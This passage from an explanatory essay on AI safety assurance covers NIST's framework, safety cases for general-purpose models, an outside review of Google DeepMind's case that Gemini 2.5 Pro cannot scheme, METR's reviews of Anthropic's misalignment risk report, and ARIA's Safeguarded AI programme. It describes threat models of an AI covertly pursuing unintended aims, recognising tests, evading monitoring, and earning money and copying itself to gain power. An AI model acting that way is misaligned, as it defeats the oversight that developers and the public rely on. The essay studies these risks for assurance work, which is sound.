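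AI-GRACE connects the organisation's aims to technical requirements more closely than NIST's framework does. It requires an acceptance criterion for every test but doesn't supply one. In the example, Cuneo and colleagues don't specify how many altered payments a bank should try, so one bank could try three and another 10,000.

The AI-GRACE paper also states that nobody has yet validated the method empirically. Its banking example can't show whether the method finds hazards that a bank would otherwise miss, because the same people invented the bank and its hazards. The paper proposes comparing AI-GRACE with existing practice on similar projects, with independent reviewers counting the requirements that each approach missed.

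### How organisations use the framework

Defenders of NIST's framework can fairly reply that it was meant to give engineers, lawyers and managers a shared vocabulary and to prompt them to consider risks they might have overlooked, and was never meant as a test. There is some evidence that it works as a starting point. The financial industry built its 230 controls on the four functions, and Cuneo and colleagues used the subcategories as reference points for their seven areas of risk.

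Organisations might cite the framework as if they had passed an assessment. NIST lets users choose their subcategories, so a company that had written several policies and tested nothing could truthfully claim to use the framework. A customer could easily take that claim to mean that the company's agent is safe.

Evidence on how often this happens is scarce. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, writes that customers, investors and regulators tend to see organisations that align with NIST's cybersecurity resources as more secure and responsible. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the Cyber AI Profile, though not binding, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. If so, companies have a reason to cite such documents whether or not they have reduced any risk. But both sources give lawyers'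 opinions about cybersecurity guidance, and neither measures how companies use the AI framework or whether its users have fewer accidents.

Banks face stronger oversight because their regulator has its own examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, including in customer service and payments. OCC (2026) covers permitted uses, testing, human control, documentation and internal audit. An examiner at the fictional bank could ask for a demonstration that the payment check rejects a changed payee. In industries without such examiners, a business customer could start by asking for the company's written risk tolerance and its latest test results.

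## General-purpose models: safety arguments without a fixed use

The company that trained the language model inside the fictional bank's assistant doesn't know whether customers will use the model to pay bills, summarise hospital records or plan a ship's route. It therefore has no stated use or setting on which to base a safety case, and no equivalent of the test with the changed payee.

Some developers have published safety cases or similar documents for these models anyway. They argue that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, however it is used.

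### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues call the analysis of a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety, and the analysis of a finished system in its context of use "downstream" safety. Working out what protections a robot needs in a care home is downstream work. Upstream work includes assessing whether a model, regardless of the product it is used in, could help someone build a biological weapon, run a cyberattack by itself, or evade its operators' control.

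The methods differ too. Downstream, engineers trace causes, for example from a sticking valve to a wrong dose to an injured patient, and add backups so that no single failure can injure someone. Upstream, developers mostly train a model before finding out what it can do. They run benchmarks and ask experts to look for weaknesses (red teaming), then retrain the model or add filters. They often have to repeat this work because models change quickly and users can adapt them.

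Upstream test results are hard to interpret downstream. Safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, while upstream tests have found that attempts to defeat safeguards succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say this seems a very long way from acceptable, but that it depends on the context, which upstream tests largely leave out. If users can talk a model into giving bad medical advice one time in five, that would rule it out for answering patients' questions but would hardly matter in a program that sorts invoices.

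### The inability argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that the developer start by listing unacceptable outcomes, then argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below some limit, such as 0.1%.

An inability argument is the claim that the model could not cause such an outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Control arguments instead rely on restrictions, such as monitoring. Trustworthiness arguments rely on evidence that the model behaves well even though it could do harm, and deference arguments rely on the judgment of a credible AI adviser.

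Clymer and colleagues' own examples show how an inability argument works:

1. *Unacceptable outcome:* an AI system acquires destructive power on its own.
2. *Strategy:* it earns money on the internet and copies itself until it has substantial resources.
3. *Proxy task:* using a browser, it opens an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, without help.
4. *Result:* the model fails, even after the developer has trained it on examples of people doing the task.

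A proxy task is a safe test that stands in for a strategy too dangerous to try. In this example, the proxy task is opening an account. If any model able to carry out the strategy could also open the account, then this model, which can't open it, can't carry out the strategy. The developer repeats this argument for every strategy the red team has identified.

Five assumptions connect the test to the world:

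| What the developer has to establish | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| Any model able to carry out the strategy could do the proxy task | A way to carry out the strategy without that ability |
| The model fails the task even after training on it | One successful attempt |
| That training brings out whatever ability the model has | A success on the same task after a different kind of training |
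| The model stays unable for as long as the safety case applies | A success in a later test, after an update or with new tools |
| The red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies | A serious strategy that the team missed |

The second assumption is the easiest to check, because anyone with enough access to the model can repeat the test. The last is the hardest to check. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the people and AI systems that might cause harm, but NASA lists "sufficient" as an unverifiable term. An assessor can examine the team's skills and budget, but may not learn that the team missed a strategy until someone else finds it.

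Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of these five assumptions and treats them as independent. The probability that all five hold is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If any of them is false, the model may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows that it is. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the probability of a catastrophe in the other 23% of cases would have to be below 0.001 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.4%, and the developer would need some other reason to believe that it is.

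Failing an easy task is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one. A model that fails to run a profitable business in a test might be only slightly short of the ability, but a model that can't open an account is very unlikely to have it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to test easier versions of each task and show a margin of safety, meaning a wide gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

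That margin shrinks as models improve. Agents that operate websites are now ordinary products, so opening an account is far too easy a task to support an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues expected this. They rated inability arguments as strong and practical but poorly suited to very capable models, because a model that could do half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They expected developers to rely more on arguments from control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference.

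McDermid and colleagues doubt that the last step would work. The AI adviser may fail in the same way as the model it judges (a common mode failure) unless it is a different model with different training data.

### A template with the blanks filled in

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers templates that developers can use for products as well as models. The templates draw on a review of 112 studies, which found three recurring weaknesses. Many safety cases claim that a system is "no worse" than another without establishing that the other has been shown to be safe. The FDA's use of predicate devices has the same problem. Many safety cases also don't specify how good the evidence has to be, and at most 10% connect their claims to monitoring after release.

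The templates sort claims by how they limit the scope of safety (for instance, to certain conditions or to a model without certain abilities) and match them with types of argument and evidence. Users have to state any threshold or comparison system, the quality of evidence required, and the changes that would trigger a new assessment.

One pattern deals with hazards that developers discover through testing. Its main claim is that system X is safe for certain tasks in context C under control K. This is how a hospital might fill it in for the record summariser, with invented details:

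| Blank | Hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| System X | One version of the summariser, including its model, instructions and search tool |
| Context C | Summaries of adult inpatients' records, in English, for ward doctors |
| Control K | The screen shows the hospital's own allergy list beside every summary |
| Argument that the control works | Engineers disconnect the list and confirm that the program then withholds the summary |
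| Argument about a discovered hazard | The summariser omitted allergies recorded only in doctors' notes, because the search tool cut off long notes. Engineers fixed the tool |
| Argument about the remaining risk | At most 1 in 1,000 summaries may omit a recorded allergy. A test on 3,000 new records found no omissions |
| Quality of evidence | Two pharmacists from outside the project decided what each summary should contain |
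| Triggers for reassessment | A new model version, a new record format, or one confirmed omission in use |

If the 3,000 records are representative, the test shows with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below the limit. An assessor could reject the case after finding that the hospital had changed the model since the test, or that the records came only from patients with short histories.

The model's developer could try to fill in the same pattern, but without a particular use in mind, they would have to enter "any" for the context. The main claim becomes an inability claim if the control is "none", or a control claim if the control is the developer's own safeguards. The pattern makes these arguments tidier but adds no evidence, because the developer has no ward and no pharmacists to decide what a good summary contains.

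A completed template can also lack a meaningful safety argument. In one of the paper's examples, a system is accepted because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's limit of 0.25, but the example doesn't define what the score measures.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that uses an inability argument. It argues that the model lacks the ability to "scheme", or covertly pursue aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the case with methods from older safety-critical industries.

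The case combines two claims:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances.
- The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both claims are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the model has the right aims, which would be harder. DeepMind supported the first claim with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with proxy tasks.

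Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately to avoid adopting each other's opinions. They then drew up their own description of the system, worked out how it might cause harm, looked for counterexamples and weighed the test results. They also wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

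The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the more important claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. They gave no probabilities because the numbers would have been too subjective and many test results overlapped.

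They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires so much stealth. Two software failures caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

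The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind's case didn't define "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues adopted a definition that includes losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's claim concerns a model acting on purpose. But the CrowdStrike update passed through ordinary controls, so it is reasonable to doubt that only an exceptionally stealthy system could get a harmful change past them.

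Several standard engineering items were missing from the published case:

| Item | What the reviewers found | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It was unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment | A research example needs less evidence than an approval |
| System definition | The case doesn't specify whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and filters | A model may be able to do more with tools than in the tests |
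| Setting | The case covers "internal deployment" but not which teams would use the model, or how people would oversee it | Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android |
| Hazard analysis and risk target | DeepMind published neither | An assessor can't tell whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| Conditions for reassessment | The case doesn't specify what observation would make it invalid | Developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack |

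The last item is particularly important for general-purpose models. A developer wants its model to understand its circumstances better because this makes the model more useful, but each improvement weakens the inability argument. By contrast, an axle counter doesn't get better at causing collisions, and its maker isn't trying to make it do so. DeepMind could have included a condition such as "this case ends when a model passes three of these tasks", replacing "three" with a number it could justify.

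DeepMind can answer some of the criticism. It has written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe, though the reviewers respond that a developer must still say what its own case covers. It also listed several weaknesses in the argument and said the case would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues praise the case as unusually explicit and say its gaps reflect the state of the field. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, and that may be unfair if DeepMind meant it only as research.

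The review took about four person-months and included only one round of comments. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing items before spending more time on it. But reviewers can insist on getting those items first only if their rejection has consequences.

### Testing at the end, or safety throughout development

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that safety cases for the most capable models start too late. The developer builds a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. They also test what happens when a bird is sucked into the engine, but that test is only one part of the safety argument.

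For a language model, earlier decisions include what to remove from the training data, which training methods to use, and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can follow. The safety case should then continue through monitoring until the developer retires the model. If the argument is based only on final tests and those tests turn out to be poor, the developer has little other evidence that the model is safe.

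Feakins and colleagues also object to defining hazards by the size of the catastrophe they could cause. If a model has learned the wrong goal, it would be odd to call this a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. In the ISO/IEC definitions, severity is a property of the risk, not the hazard.

Their alternative argument covers two dangers: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer gives evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is more complete, but the main claim, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, is no more tied to a particular use than the claims they criticise. A record of careful decisions could also become mostly paperwork, as with the logs in AMLAS. The developer would still need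 to specify, for each decision, what result would show that the decision had failed. If the developer filtered the training data, for instance, a test could show whether the finished model still contained the information the filter was supposed to remove.

Researchers also disagree about whether someone should argue against the safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case", so that a regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. McDermid and colleagues thought this might have considerable merit. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Habli co-wrote both this paper and McDermid's. The counter-cases about Gemini are a small experiment with the idea. They produced useful objections to the tests, to human oversight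 and to the lack of evidence about DeepMind's own processes, but the same team had already found some of these objections by other means.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's most capable models as of the summer, including one it had not released. The section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) makes eight numbered claims, which combine several of Clymer and colleagues' argument types. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an inability argument. Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, is a trustworthiness argument. Claims 5 and 6, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned, form a control argument.

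Anthropic lists limitations that affect more than one of these arguments, so the arguments are not independent and several could fail together. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models may recognise tests, and understand how people monitor them, better than researchers believe. This could weaken the evidence about what the models can do, how they behave and whether monitoring would catch misbehaviour.

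METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or how Anthropic had trained the models. They judged the report far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

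The reviewers accepted the safety argument's conclusion but little of its reasoning. The part they accepted was essentially an inability argument, which becomes weaker as models become more capable.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples that readers of the public version could not see, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

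METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

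| Review | What the reviewers saw | Developer's control over the published review |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on Google DeepMind | The published safety case and related public documents | It could comment on a draft |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | The internal report, other private data and staff interviews | It could redact private information, and removed most of the key evidence |

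The reviewers with the most access wrote the assessment that is hardest for others to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

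That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a second review team could still examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and report whether it agreed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold evidence at least state that it exists and what role it plays in the argument. METR did something similar by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

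Some evidence suggests that reviews can change what developers publish. After an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) issued an updated version and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. But METR can't withhold approval from a model, as EASA can from an aircraft. Reviews also stay useful for less time if models improve faster. ETV Bharat reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

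### Harms that no sector regulator covers

Despite these weaknesses, it wouldn't be enough to drop upstream safety cases and have each industry assess its own products. McDermid and colleagues explain why, even though they strongly favour analysis in context.

In the UK, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency could assess a language model that plans voyages for commercial ships. The agency would know what a safe route looks like and could require the operator to test the model in fog or near shallow water. But it has neither the legal power nor the staff to consider whether somebody could use the same model to influence an election. No shipping company, hospital or bank would have to cover that risk in its safety case either, because none of them would be using the model for that purpose.

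Some harms also affect several sectors at once. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. The rail regulator might reasonably accept an hour's failure because passengers could take a bus, and the bus regulator might accept one because they could take a train. But if the same model runs both systems, both could fail together, and passengers could not rely on either alternative.

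The theft of a model is another example. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine what it does, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. McDermid and colleagues compare such events to an aircraft engine bursting, which can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Engineers call this a "particular risk" and analyse it separately, because its effects spread across systems they would otherwise treat as independent. A hospital can't prevent the theft of a model it rents, so the developer has to supply the argument that the weights are secure.

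McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators take responsibility for these risks and for direct uses of general-purpose models, such as political manipulation. The national regulators would also advise sector regulators, who would continue to assess products in their own fields and report any problem that might affect other fields. Upstream arguments would then be narrower and easier to defend, because a developer would have to show that its model is hard to steal and of little help to weapon makers, but not that it is safe in a hospital.

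### From model tests to prompts for an application

The hospital could still learn from the developer's tests. McDermid and colleagues propose turning upstream findings into "deviation classes", general ways a model departs from what people intended. Downstream analysts would use these classes as cues when looking for hazards in a particular system.

The idea comes from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which engineers check a design against a short list of words. For a pipe, "omission" prompts them to ask what happens if no liquid arrives, and "too much" what happens if the pressure is too high. The words for AI would be more specific. One is distributional shift, when a model meets conditions that differ from its training data. If a car's model learned to drive in France, an analyst in Germany would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing,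 and whether they are the same size, since a smaller sign might be readable only from a shorter distance.

The hospital's record summariser shows how the whole chain might work. The figures are invented:

1. *Model test:* when summarising long documents, the model leaves out 1% of important facts, mostly ones that appear only once.
2. *Deviation class:* omission of facts that the source doesn't repeat.
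3. *Prompt:* which facts might appear only once in a patient's record, and who could get hurt without them?
4. *Hazard:* a pharmacist points out that a doctor may have noted a penicillin allergy once, four years ago. The summary leaves it out, and another doctor prescribes penicillin.
5. *Requirement:* the program shall show every recorded allergy, and the hospital shall test this on its own records.

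A rough estimate helps to decide how much work the hazard deserves. Suppose the hospital produces 20,000 summaries a year, 2,000 of them for patients with a serious drug allergy. If the 1% rate applied, 20 summaries would omit the allergy. If doctors then prescribed the drug in 5% of those cases, there would be about one such prescription a year. A pharmacist who catches nine out of ten of these prescriptions would reduce the number that reach patients to about one in ten years. But a pharmacist who relies on the same summary would not see the allergy either, and the rate would remain about one a year.

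The hospital should not rely on the 1% figure. The developer may have measured it on news articles and reports, while medical notes are full of abbreviations and copied text. The analyst can use the deviation class to decide what to look for, but only a test on the hospital's own records can show how often the deviation happens there. This division of work would have prevented the earlier misunderstanding about who had tested for missing allergies.

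McDermid and colleagues describe the proposal as speculative. Engineers can say exactly what counts as a deviation in a pipe because it has an intended flow, but a general-purpose model has no single intended output. Two doctors, for example, may disagree about what belongs in a summary. Developers would also have to describe their findings in enough detail for an analyst to use. "The model sometimes makes mistakes" would be too vague to help, and a very long list would help little more.

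There is also no evidence yet that these classes help analysts find more hazards. HySAFE-AI made a similar translation when it turned "hallucination" into "phantom pedestrian", but it did not compare the results with an analysis that used ordinary prompts. In the hospital example, the old HAZOP word "omission" might have been enough to make the pharmacist think of allergies. To test the classes fairly, researchers could give several teams the same product, provide the classes to only half of them, and compare the hazards they found.

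Doing all this by hand would be too slow when so many products are built on each model, so McDermid and colleagues also want tools that insert simulated deviations into a system. For the summariser, engineers could remove the allergy from one in every hundred summaries in a simulated ward and count how often the doctors noticed.

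## Safeguarded AI: a common mathematical language for many applications

The deviation classes that McDermid and colleagues propose would pass warnings from a general-purpose model to the people who analyse one product. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a much more ambitious project, Safeguarded AI. This £59 million research programme aims to create a single mathematical language in which people could state and prove the safety of a power grid, a drug supply chain or a piece of software.

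### Three parts of a guarantee

The programme builds on "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for powerful or safety-critical AI, because testers may miss the one input that leads to disaster. They want a quantitative guarantee, which needs three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs change its surroundings.
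- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Safeguarded AI includes a world model because most harms happen outside the computer. An engineer can study a controller alone and prove that it never outputs a command for more than 40 litres of water, but proving that a tank never overflows also requires a description of the tank.

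A world model can represent uncertainty with a probability when people know how likely something is, and with a range of values when they don't. In the second case, the proof has to hold for every value in the range. The guarantee can also be something weaker than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure.

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, described a "gatekeeper" in the original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It would stand between a capable AI system and the world, and let the AI act only within limits proved safe for the particular application. The check on an airline agent's cancellations is similar but simpler, and it doesn't model what happens after a cancellation.

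### A tank with a proof

Suppose an AI system has designed a controller for a 1,000-litre water tank. The figures are invented.

1. *World model:* the tank holds *x* litres. Each minute the controller adds *u* litres, either 0 or 40, and users draw *d* litres. Nobody can predict *d*, but it is always between 10 and 30. So next level = *x* + *u* − *d*.
2. *Specification:* starting from 500 litres, the level stays between 100 and 900.
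3. *Controller:* add 40 litres if the level is below 500, and otherwise add nothing.
4. *Certificate:* the level never leaves the range from 470 to 530.

A certificate is evidence that makes a proof easy to check. Here an assessor needs to confirm only three facts. The starting level, 500, is inside the range. The whole range is inside the limits of 100 and 900. And no single minute can take the level out of the range:

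- From 470 up to 500, the controller adds 40 and users draw 10 to 30. The level rises by 10 to 30 litres and ends between 480 and 530.
- From 500 to 530, the controller adds nothing. The level falls by 10 to 30 litres and ends between 470 and 520.

If the level can't leave the range in any single minute, it can never leave. The proof therefore covers every possible pattern of demand, which no finite set of tests could do.

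Somebody still had to think of the range, which is easy for a tank but can be extremely hard for a power grid with thousands of components. Checking a proposed certificate is usually much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple's plan depends on this difference. A powerful AI system that nobody fully trusts can search for certificates, and a small program that people have verified checks them.

### A valid proof and an overflowing tank

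Now suppose the level sensor freezes at 480. The controller reads 480 every minute and keeps adding 40 litres. If users draw 20 litres a minute, the level passes 900 after about 20 minutes, and the tank overflows about five minutes later.

The proof is still valid, but the world model contains a false assumption because it uses *x* for both the water in the tank and the sensor reading. An assessor could check the stated limit on demand against the water meter's records. The assumption about the sensor is harder to challenge because nobody wrote it down, just as a motor supplier might never think to mention towing.

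The modellers could allow for a sensor that can be wrong by up to 20 litres either way. The controller might then add water at any level below 520, or fail to add it at any level from 480 up. The same reasoning as before gives a wider range, 450 to 550, still well within the limits. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, calls this kind of model a sound over-approximation (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). The true level is always among those the model allows, though the model doesn't predict exactly which one it will be.

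A frozen sensor makes this model wrong too, since the error soon exceeds 20 litres. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. In the model, the level rises by at least 10 litres in every minute that the controller adds water, so it rises by at least 50 litres in five such minutes. Two sensor errors of 20 litres could hide at most 40 litres of that rise, so if the reading hasn't changed, the model is wrong. The tank would hold at most 670 litres by then, leaving plenty of time for a separate float switch to shut the inlet.

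Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for how much a doubtful model weakens a proof. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, the specification will hold for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million per minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the result is

0.999999^525,600 ≈ 0.59.

A flawless proof would then guarantee only a 59% chance that the tank stays within its limits for a year. The real chance may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an overflow. But to guarantee 99.9%, the engineers would have to show that ε is no more than about one in 500 million. That figure has to come from the failure records of sensors and valves, not from the proof. Engineers already use these records to justify a safety integrity level.

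### What applications would share

Engineers already use many modelling languages, such as differential equations for flowing water, Markov processes for random breakdowns, and Petri nets for processes with many steps running at once. Safeguarded AI aims to build a common foundation that can express all of these. Dalrymple calls it a "meta-ontology", meaning a framework in which experts in each field could list the kinds of things that exist, rather than such a list itself.

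One reason to use a common foundation is that systems affect each other. Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown, which slows an epidemic but also changes when people use electricity. If the epidemic model and the grid model share a foundation, somebody can connect them without rewriting either. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the theory, seven of them now closed. The projects are meant to produce a single definition of the shared languages, about as long as a dissertation.

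Applications would also share a database of proofs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan published in May 2026, describes a database that accepts a theorem only if it comes with a proof that passes the checker. Many AI agents could work on different parts at once, and adding a fact would not require rechecking everything. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis of today's SQL databases.

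None of this determines whether 900 litres is the right limit for the tank. Each application has to supply its own world model, specification and acceptable risk. Examples from Dalrymple and colleagues show how much that can involve:

| Application | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another programming language | Which inputs the program can receive, and what an attacker can do | The new program does the same as the old one and has none of the listed kinds of vulnerability |
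| Driving a car | Scenarios with roads, weather and the behaviour of other road users | A rulebook, with a smaller set of core rules for the backup system |
| Medical diagnosis | The human body and outside causes of disease | Diagnose precisely, explain the causes and recommend effective treatment |

A programmer could start work on the first row tomorrow, but the last row requires a mathematical model of the human body. Its specification is little more than a description of good medicine. The words "precisely" and "effective" are no easier to check than "appropriate" in the AI Act, and someone would have to decide what they mean before putting them into a formal language.

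Dalrymple therefore plans to look for early applications that scientists already understand well, that aren't too sensitive to their starting conditions, and that have an existing method to compare with. More science won't settle how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide that through collective deliberation, and the programme includes social science research on how to do this.

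### How the programme changed

The first version of the plan, in February 2024, had three parts: the shared tools, machine learning to help use them, and applications. ARIA planned to recruit the application teams last. After feedback that the tools might not suit anyone's needs, Dalrymple moved the first call for application teams to directly after the call for theory. The teams would find out what users needed and draft models by hand before the tools existed, so their findings could shape the tools. This added some bottom-up work to an otherwise top-down programme.

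ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for about ten teams and planned a further £8.4 million for a second phase. Nine teams were working by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The machine-learning part changed next. ARIA (2025) had planned to give one non-profit £18 million to adapt AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. In November 2025 it announced that it had stopped the selection process. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this was because every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the shared tools and widened their scope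 from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

ARIA dropped the planned second phase on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though the existing teams will finish their projects. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than general access through a chatbot. On its programme page, ARIA says that fast progress disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

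Cybersecurity also produces results sooner, and the need is urgent because AI is making attacks cheaper. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million, mostly for three to six "blue teams" that will build important software and prove its main security properties. Such proofs have been very laborious. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code. ARIA expects AI to do most of the verification work.

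These changes are poor evidence about whether it is better to start with general tools or applications. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant before awarding it, mainly because of the speed of AI progress elsewhere.

### Results from the application teams

The most detailed published results come from SAILS, a team led by the start-up HASH that works on the supply of medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products. These results cover what users need and how to model supply chains. They do not yet address safety, since ARIA's summary includes no proven limit on shortages and no comparison with existing planning methods.

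Oxford leads two of the other projects. One is writing safety specifications and test problems for AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. The other studies AI for business processes, using an established verification tool called PRISM. Each project set out to write its own benchmarks. That makes sense while the common language is unfinished, but it means nobody has yet shown that one foundation can serve a power grid, a business process and a drug supply chain equally well. There is still time to show this, because the University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists its project with AstraZeneca as running until the end of November 2027.

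### Whether the model is the hard part

Many critics accept that computers can check proofs, but doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model and specification. One of them, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, replied to Ammann's defence of it. The critic complains that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood systems when arguing that the method is feasible, but powerful AI in general when arguing that it is necessary. The critic also asks for a working demonstration, and says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

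The tank answers the point about monitoring, because the guarantee only ever applied to the model. (It also shows why "guaranteed safe" is a risky name, since a customer may not hear the condition attached to it.)

Ammann considers the method unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She sees electricity grids and supply chains as a better fit, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. So a bank or hospital that wants assurance about a general-purpose model would first have to define its own application.

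She also argues that a model can leave a lot out and still support a proof, provided it errs on the side of caution. But that caution can also make a proof impossible. Suppose firefighters sometimes connect a hose to the tank and draw 60 litres a minute. A cautious modeller might raise the upper limit on demand from 30 to 60. No controller can then meet the specification, because the hose might run for ever and a controller can add only 40 litres a minute. If the fire service can show that it never draws water for more than 15 minutes at a time, with at least an hour in between, the level won't fall below 160 litres (assuming an accurate sensor), and a proof is possible again. The modeller needed a fact about firefighting, which no improvement in the common language would have provided.

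Ammann's own example from biology has a similar drawback. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would avoid simulating the whole body, but it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

The main reply to the critics is that AI can help write models and specifications, and people can audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise a proposed specification, or to find cases where two versions disagree. For the tank, an engineer could ask the AI for a situation where the proof holds but the tank still overflows. A good AI system might well suggest a frozen sensor.

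There is better evidence that AI can help with the proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. Models have improved since, but the benchmark provided the specifications, so it didn't test whether models can write them, which is the part critics worry about.

A more recent project came closer to real use. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that AI agents took four weeks to prove important properties of parts of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the proof failed. This is a useful check on the specification, because the flawed versions would have passed if the specification had been too weak. People still gave input and reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification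 by the Signal Foundation had made the project faster.

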